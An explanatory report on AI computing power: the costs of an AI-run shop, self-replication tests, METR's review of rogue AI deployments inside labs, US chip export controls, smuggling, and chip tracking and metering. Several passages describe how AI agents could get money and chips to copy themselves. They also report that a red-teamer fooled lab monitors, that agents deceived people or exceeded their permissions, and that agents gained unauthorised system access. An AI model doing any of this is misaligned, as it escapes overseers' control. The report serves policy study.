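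The shop initially lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. By its own calculation, the shop needed to bring in about $500 a day to break even, half of it for rent. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money.

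If Andon Market broke even, it would still need to make $753 a day in profit to rent eight H100s on demand. But a new shop with high rent is a hard test for any manager, and many shops run by people lose money in their first months. Online work has lower fixed costs and would suit an AI system better.

People also did much of the work that would have been hardest for an AI acting alone. Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. Luna had a company's backing when it hired decorators by phone and applied for a loan.

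An agent could also pay for computing power with money that people had given it for something else. Luna's $100,000 would have rented eight H100s for more than four months at the on-demand price, even if the shop had earned nothing. Software for giving agents access to money is becoming more common. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 finance tools for AI agents by how much they let an agent do. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let agents carry out transactions, not just read and analyse data.

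### Tests of self-replication

An AI would need to do more than earn money to run a copy of itself elsewhere. RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the abilities it would need. The tests fall into four groups: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. One test is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

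The institute tracked results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble starting copies and keeping them running.

An AI that averages 60% on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If it had to succeed at four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The chance would be lower if the last stages were harder, as the tests suggest they are. It could be higher if the AI could try again after each failure, but in the real world a failed attempt might alert someone.

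The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. A model could hide its abilities by doing badly on tests on purpose, so the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning about this and found none. It cautioned that its methods might miss some cases.

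These results are more than a year old. If open models have stayed four to eight months behind, some would have reached the 60% level by spring 2026. But that gap was measured on general tests of ability, so it may not apply to self-replication. An open model's weights are already public, which removes one of the four stages.

### Whether rogue copies could reach a large scale

An AI may find it easiest to gain chips inside the company that made it, because its weights are already there, the chips are connected by fast links, and it would not have to rent them. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the risk of "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

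METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also found that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR based its view of the agents' abilities on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, the skills a hidden deployment depends on.

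METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read it, so METR concluded that a model would find it very hard to do the same.

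One objection to this reassurance is that an active investigation starts only once somebody suspects something. A small deployment could also contain many copies, since an agent that gained 18 servers of eight H100s each could run more than 1,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Another objection is that the findings are already dated, because companies have since released stronger models. METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

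The finding about motive may also overstate the danger. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, but they did so to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but the public accounts link this access to the agents' assigned tasks and describe no attempt to gain chips to run more copies of themselves.

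A developer can't simply switch off copies of an AI system that run outside its data centres, but those copies have to pay for their own growth. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, describes rogue AIs appearing in mid-2026 after the release of a capable open model. They grow exponentially to about 100,000 by November, and 70% of them work to generate income. November 2026 passed with no public sign of anything like this.

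At 58 copies per server, 100,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 13,800 H100s. Renting them at the median on-demand price would cost about $1.3 million a day, or $470 million a year. To reach that scale within months, the copies would have to make far more money than AI systems have made in any of the experiments with shops, or get it by crime. They would also have to rent about 1,700 servers during a shortage without any provider noticing.

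A rogue population could matter without growing that large. On one view, roughly human-level copies would survive and spread, but companies and governments could shut them out of most of the world's GPUs, and their position would worsen as people handled the production of new chips more carefully. The copies would need much greater abilities or resources to threaten a government, but finding and removing a few thousand of them spread across many providers could still be slow and expensive.

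## Export controls on chips and their effect on speed

The most important government limits on who can buy fast chips are US export controls on sales to China, which began in October 2022. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell China a powerful AI chip. The rules identify these chips by figures such as operations per second and memory bandwidth. These figures affect speed in different ways, so a rule can reduce the number of copies of an AI system a buyer can run without slowing any of them.

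### What the rules measure

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links hamper training, in which chips exchange large amounts of data, but hardly affect the speed of a single copy of a model, which needs only small exchanges.

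The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also set a presumption that BIS would deny licences for China. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the new rule dropped the link limit and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was meant to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. A lower tier, described by Export Compliance Daily, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

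Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20's is 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's.

The first control on memory came in December 2024 and applied to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor. It covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Each of the five memory stacks in an H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes per second, so a stack would have to cover at least 335 square millimetres, several times its real size, to fall outside the control. The rule can also reach HBM made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). This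 matters because South Korean companies make most of the world's supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some exports of HBM below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, but only by companies based in the United States or certain partner countries.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence too, as did any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use such chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

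| Date | What the rule covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic together with links | TPP of 4,800 and 600 GB/s |
| October 2023, upper tier | Arithmetic or density | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier | Arithmetic with density | TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | More than 2 GB/s per mm² |
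| April 2025 | Memory or link bandwidth | The H20's level, set by letter |
| January 2026 | Chips eligible for case-by-case review | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total |

### One copy and many copies on the H20

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic power but 21% more memory bandwidth. Either chip can hold Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, which take up 70 GB. The table below applies the one-chip formula to Nvidia's specifications and includes the H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory.

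| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second, one copy | Maximum tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 57 | 2,114 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.3 | 80 | 47 | 14,136 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 69 | 14,136 |

The H20 runs a single copy of an AI system faster than the chip that the 2022 and 2023 export rules kept out of China. As the number of copies grows, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic power much sooner than that chip does.

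| Copies | H20, tokens per second each | H100, tokens per second each | H20 total | H100 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 47 | 57 | 47 |
| 37 | 57 | 47 | 2,114 | 1,744 |
| 100 | 21 | 47 | 2,114 | 4,714 |
| 300 | 7 | 47 | 2,114 | 14,136 |

These figures leave out the key-value caches, and including them favours the H20. With the weights loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left and an H20 has 26 GB. At one byte per value, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token, so the H100 has room for the caches of only 7 copies with contexts of 8,000 tokens, compared with 19 on the H20. The H20 would produce about 800 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 290, including the time to read the caches. The H100's advantage appears when an operator spreads the weights over many chips, which frees enough memory on each one for large batches.

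Reading a prompt depends on arithmetic speed, so the H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to do it. A 10,000-token prompt takes 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H100. The H20 makes up the lost time only if the answer is at least 11% as long as the prompt. The median coding request in the Azure records had a long prompt and a very short answer, so the H100 would have finished it first. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens to answer a short question would finish sooner on the H20.

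The H20's speed lead over the H100 nearly disappears when the chips are used in groups. Under Erdil's simple formula, top speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so a well-sized group of H20s would run one copy of a model about 7% faster than a group of H100s.

The H20 is far weaker than the H100 for training. A developer would need about 6,700 H20s, plus the electricity and networking to run them, to match the arithmetic power of 1,000 H100s. Limits on TPP therefore restrict training and the number of users a company can serve. The memory limit of April 2025 was the first to target the speed at which each copy of a model writes.

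### The H200 sales

The United States began allowing licensed H20 sales again in mid-2025. In December, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by letting chips below both of its thresholds qualify for case-by-case review instead of facing a presumption of denial.

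BIS set the thresholds just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and reads 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds both. The memory threshold counts only DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM, and not the SRAM that makes Groq and Cerebras chips so fast at running a single copy of a model. A Cerebras wafer would still exceed the TPP threshold, since it can do as much arithmetic as dozens of GPUs.

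The exporter also has to certify that its sales won't delay US orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples of each shipment. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff.

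Nvidia needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington to sell its H200 chips in China. In January, Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Officials were also considering whether to make companies buy a certain share of Chinese chips.

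By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies held back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could add hidden weaknesses while the chips passed through the United States. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

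In August, Beijing began approving some imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses by then allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that companies had to keep most of these outside the mainland. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each over the following months. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing a Reuters report, says about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

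The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives sales of $2.4 billion for all licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of those chips as sold or the estimate is too high.

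If the estimate is right, the chips in Hong Kong could serve many users. At the setting Erdil expects commercial providers to choose, 600,000 H100s would run about 4.4 million copies of Llama 3.1 405B, and the same number of H200s should run at least as many. The 10,000 chips that one large company obtained would run about 72,000 copies.

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but didn't explain why. By then, US chipmakers had approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 chips, including H200s and MI325Xs, according to records described in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. For most of 2026, then, Beijing restricted H200s in mainland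 China more tightly than Washington did.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips the controls forbid. According to Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy*, US authorities in Texas broke up a network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 5,300 chips. The smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In a larger case in 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

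Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators find, so the total is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The best-known current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. US officials suspect it of routing large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies this. As of 1 December 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* lists no public charges.

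The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese open models. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers trained these models on banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns could show which hardware a developer used, but not whether the developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

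### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could use them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, The Korea Times reports, citing S&P Global. This appeared legal because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

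Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries, except for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

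The threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the commercial setting, that many chips would run about 5,500 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, which is enough for a medium-sized business, but they are far too few to train a leading model or serve a country. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still run a copy of the model at top speed, which takes 48 H100s.

Renting abroad may have supplied far more computing power than licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion per quarter, would total less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the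 chips. While supply is this short, export controls mostly affect who gets the chips, with little effect on the total number available.

### Huawei and its memory supply

Huawei makes the Ascend series, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had reason to give a low number, and the higher number was only a plan. The 880,000 chips the United States has approved would exceed either figure.

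The 910C also shows why a country can match another in serial speed before matching it in total computing power. It reads about 3.2 terabytes per second from memory, nearly as much as an H100. By the one-chip formula, it would run one copy of 8-bit Llama 3 70B at 46 tokens per second, compared with 47 on the H100. It has roughly four-fifths of the H100's arithmetic power, at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Software and delays between chips could make the real gap larger.

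Each 910C needs 128 GB of HBM, so the December 2024 rule limits how many Huawei can build. Stockpiled memory from South Korea helped at first. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next generation of chips would use HBM of its own design. It planned a version for the end of 2026 with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, the same as the H20's. Huawei announced the memory's speed, but the number of copies of AI systems China can run depends more on how much of the memory is produced.

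### What Chinese developers are short of

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been the obstacle. In their December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading private models because it was trained with less computing power.

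Serving users competes with research for the same chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting existing demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a large amount to new research. The Indian Express reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China".

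Export controls seem to affect training most. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who thinks existing H20s and H200s can sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months. He expects more difficulty when they need larger clusters to train their next flagship models, because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its admission about training is stronger evidence than its reassurance about current operations.

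None of these statements is about how fast a single copy runs. A company short of chips can keep each copy fast and turn some users away, or run larger batches and slow everyone down. Its customers may therefore wait longer even if the hardware could answer quickly. The controls lower the maximum serial speed more directly by blocking access to Blackwell GPUs and wafer-scale processors.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the export controls, though people often judge them by it. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the four-to-eight-month lag of open models in 2025 may seem a rough guide, but it also depends on money, talent, how long companies hold back their private models, and how much developers learn from rivals' published work and model outputs. If some Chinese models were trained on Blackwell chips, a short lag may partly reflect leaks in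 the controls. A lag in ability also doesn't show how many people a company can serve.

### Whether the controls keep a lead or create a rival

Supporters of the controls point first to what Chinese companies do to get American chips. They rent most of Johor's data-centre capacity, and buyers pay smugglers for chips that come with no warranty or support. When it seemed in November that Washington would tighten the rules, Chinese companies rushed to rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*. Shares in the Chinese model developers Z.AI and MiniMax fell by 12% and 8.4% in a day. None of this would make much sense if Chinese chips were an adequate and plentiful substitute.

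The case against selling H200s to China is stronger if the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chip-making equipment hold. Huawei then can't quickly make enough chips to substitute for H200s, so every H200 sold adds to China's total computing power.

Opponents have argued since the controls began that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In this view, developers who write their software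 for Huawei's chips won't come back, and the United States will lose the influence that comes from supplying them.

The best evidence for this side is China's cool response to the H200. James judges that the chips came too late because domestic ones had already taken over the market. Repeated reversals in US policy also make it risky for a business to depend on American chips. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade-research academy, told Global Times that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The H20 went from legal to restricted and back, which gives companies good reason to buy a slower chip that no foreign government can withdraw.

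Yet the same events weaken the argument for selling. Beijing turned away American chips when they were available, and considered a quota for domestic ones. Its support for Chinese chipmakers therefore doesn't depend on a US ban, and lifting the ban may do little to slow them. Opponents of the ban can answer that Beijing adopted this policy only after years of controls had given it reason not to rely on American suppliers. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, but its largest internet companies still bought mainly from Nvidia until then, so the controls probably sped up a change the government already wanted.

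Both sides could be right over different periods. The controls could leave China short of computing power for several years and still end its need for American chips sooner. How much they benefit the United States depends on how soon AI systems reach the abilities it most wants to have before China does. The near-term shortage matters more if that happens within two or three years, while the growth of a rival Chinese chip industry matters more if it takes fifteen.

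## Rules and devices that limit how computing power is used

Export controls mainly determine who can buy a chip. Other measures, most of them still proposals, would limit what the owner can do with it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through its chips, an approach called compute governance. Large-scale AI is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. They are also quantifiable, so officials can measure and verify how much computing power someone has. The fourth reason is that a few companies dominate key steps in making chips. A government that tracks chips can therefore see who is developing advanced AI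 and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

These reasons apply most strongly to large numbers of chips. In Erdil's fastest setting, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B runs on 48 H100s, which draw about 34 kilowatts, and an installation of that size is easy to overlook. Big training runs and large populations of copies are therefore much easier to govern through compute than one fast copy is.

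| Measure | What it counts or controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total training operations above 10²⁵ | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Total training operations above 10²⁶ | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Total training operations above 10²⁶ | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US remote-access rule | Capacity that data centres provide to Chinese-headquartered companies | In force since 19 November |
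| Remote Access Security Act | The government's power to regulate remote access | Bill, through the House only |
| AI Overwatch Act | Chip sales and remote access | Bill, attached to the defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Where exported chips are | Bill, attached to the defence package |
| Metering and speed limits on chips | Operations, time or speed | Proposal |
| Caps on running compute | Operations per second | Proposal |
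| International agreement on AI training | Training operations and the size of chip groups | Proposal |

### Training thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of models above that level must report safety incidents and publish how they manage severe risks.

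Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

This formula does not include running speed. Meta trained both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70B model and nearly 4 × 10²⁵ for the 405B model. Only the 405B model is above the EU threshold, but the 70B model runs about 2.4 times as fast on the same kind of chip, according to Erdil's square-root rule.

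A model can be among the fastest in the world and still fall below all of these thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half the EU threshold. Cerebras reports running it at more than 4,400 tokens per second, one of the highest speeds claimed for a model of that size.

Training thresholds also don't account for the gains from using more computing power after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or having many copies answer the same question.

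### Checks on cloud customers

The US rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the closest thing to a legal limit on the computing power used to run AI models. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a rate, equal to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits, so the length of the rental doesn't affect whether a customer reaches it. The rule cites both running and training advanced models as concerns. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

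The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. So Chinese companies could apparently rent just under the limit at each of ten unconnected sites. Those sites would have about 7,600 H100s, enough to run about 55,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at the commercial setting. Training one large model across unconnected sites would be far harder, so the rule restricts training models more than running them.

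The government relies on companies to enforce the rule by checking their customers. An exporter has to keep records showing that a foreign data centre checks who directly or indirectly owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so a data centre that later starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if the original sale was legal. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January, requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their own remote users.

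Customer checks can miss a buyer who hides behind shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate these checks as moderately effective, noting that they can screen customers before a sale but not supervise them afterward. They suggest also auditing how much capacity each cloud provider supplies to each customer, though nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls.

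The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had called for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act without one.

That law, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access, much as it does for exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Congress may achieve the same result through the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that this act also includes provisions on remote access and that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century,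 so the AI Overwatch Act is likely to become law.

Nvidia has also indicated that it won't sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Because this limit is a share, a provider with 100,000 GPUs could rent almost 50,000 to Chinese companies and still comply. The federal threshold is stricter for any large provider.

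### How a chip can prove where it is

Customer checks don't show whether a buyer has moved the chips. Delay-based location verification does this by timing a chip's reply to a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip, and the buyer registers where the chip will operate.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
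3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Without the key, another machine can't produce the same signature.
4. The server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, this gives a maximum distance.
5. Other servers repeat the measurement, and the chip must be somewhere within the area that all the results allow.
6. Officials compare this area with the registered location and investigate if the two don't match.

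The chip's maximum distance from the landmark server is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. Suppose a buyer registers a chip in Johor, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 1,970 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply. The check takes almost none of the chip's time, so it does not noticeably slow the AI copies the chip runs.

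Working out a chip's position more exactly is harder because signals follow cables rather than straight lines, and travel through them at about two-thirds of the speed of light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to estimate the most likely location using past measurements from each server. For export controls, though, it is often enough to show that a chip isn't in China.

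Adding delay can only make a chip seem farther away, but a faster connection can make it seem closer if officials set the time limit too loosely. For example, if they assume that ordinary internet traffic takes 20 milliseconds to reach a chip 1,000 kilometres away and return, a smuggler with a direct fibre line could get a reply from Hainan to Singapore in about the same time. Setting the limit below 13 milliseconds would prevent this, but honest owners would then need a server within about 650 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers around countries where smuggling is a high risk.

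Other weaknesses don't depend on distance. An attacker could take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and put it in another machine at the registered location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) examines another way to identify GPUs, which could in principle make a stolen key less useful. Location verification also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

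### From prototype to bill

Engineers have already tested a basic version on H100s. Nvidia later confirmed that it was developing a similar system based on its own servers, with Blackwell chips reportedly the first to use it. These steps came sooner than the two to four years estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rated the method's feasibility as high but described its precision as relatively low.

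In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This supports Foster's account, at least for recent chips in data centres that cooperate.

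In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that doesn't require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reveal whether chips have been diverted, and could choose periodic inspections instead of signal-delay measurements. It would also have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the defence package as well.

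Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners can prepare for periodic inspections by moving evidence elsewhere. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the 2026 case over smuggled servers supports the point. US prosecutors allege that the three accused, all linked to the server maker Super Micro, hid that the real servers had gone to China by staging non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. A replica with no working chip could not have signed a landmark server's message.

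Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check that is hard to fake. Officials would choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty ones. At one US computing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

### Meters and licences on the chip

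A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing, so some researchers propose that chips measure or limit their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already have counters for operations, memory access, communication between chips and power use. Manufacturers could add circuits that compare these counts with a maximum set by a licence.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay arguing against building AI that surpasses people in general, describes how such a licence could work. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, permits a certain amount of computation. When the owner has used it up, the chip needs new permission to continue. If the governor permits only small amounts at a time, it can stop a model by refusing to renew the permission. An allowance of 10²¹ operations would keep an H100 running at full speed for about 12 days,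 or let copies of Llama 3.1 405B write about 1.2 billion tokens.

Whether a licence discourages speed depends on the unit it is measured in. Fast and slow copies of the same model do about the same arithmetic per token, so a licence for a number of operations doesn't discourage speed, but a licence for chip time does. In Erdil's figures, doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 170 times as much chip time per token, so the same allowance would produce far less text.

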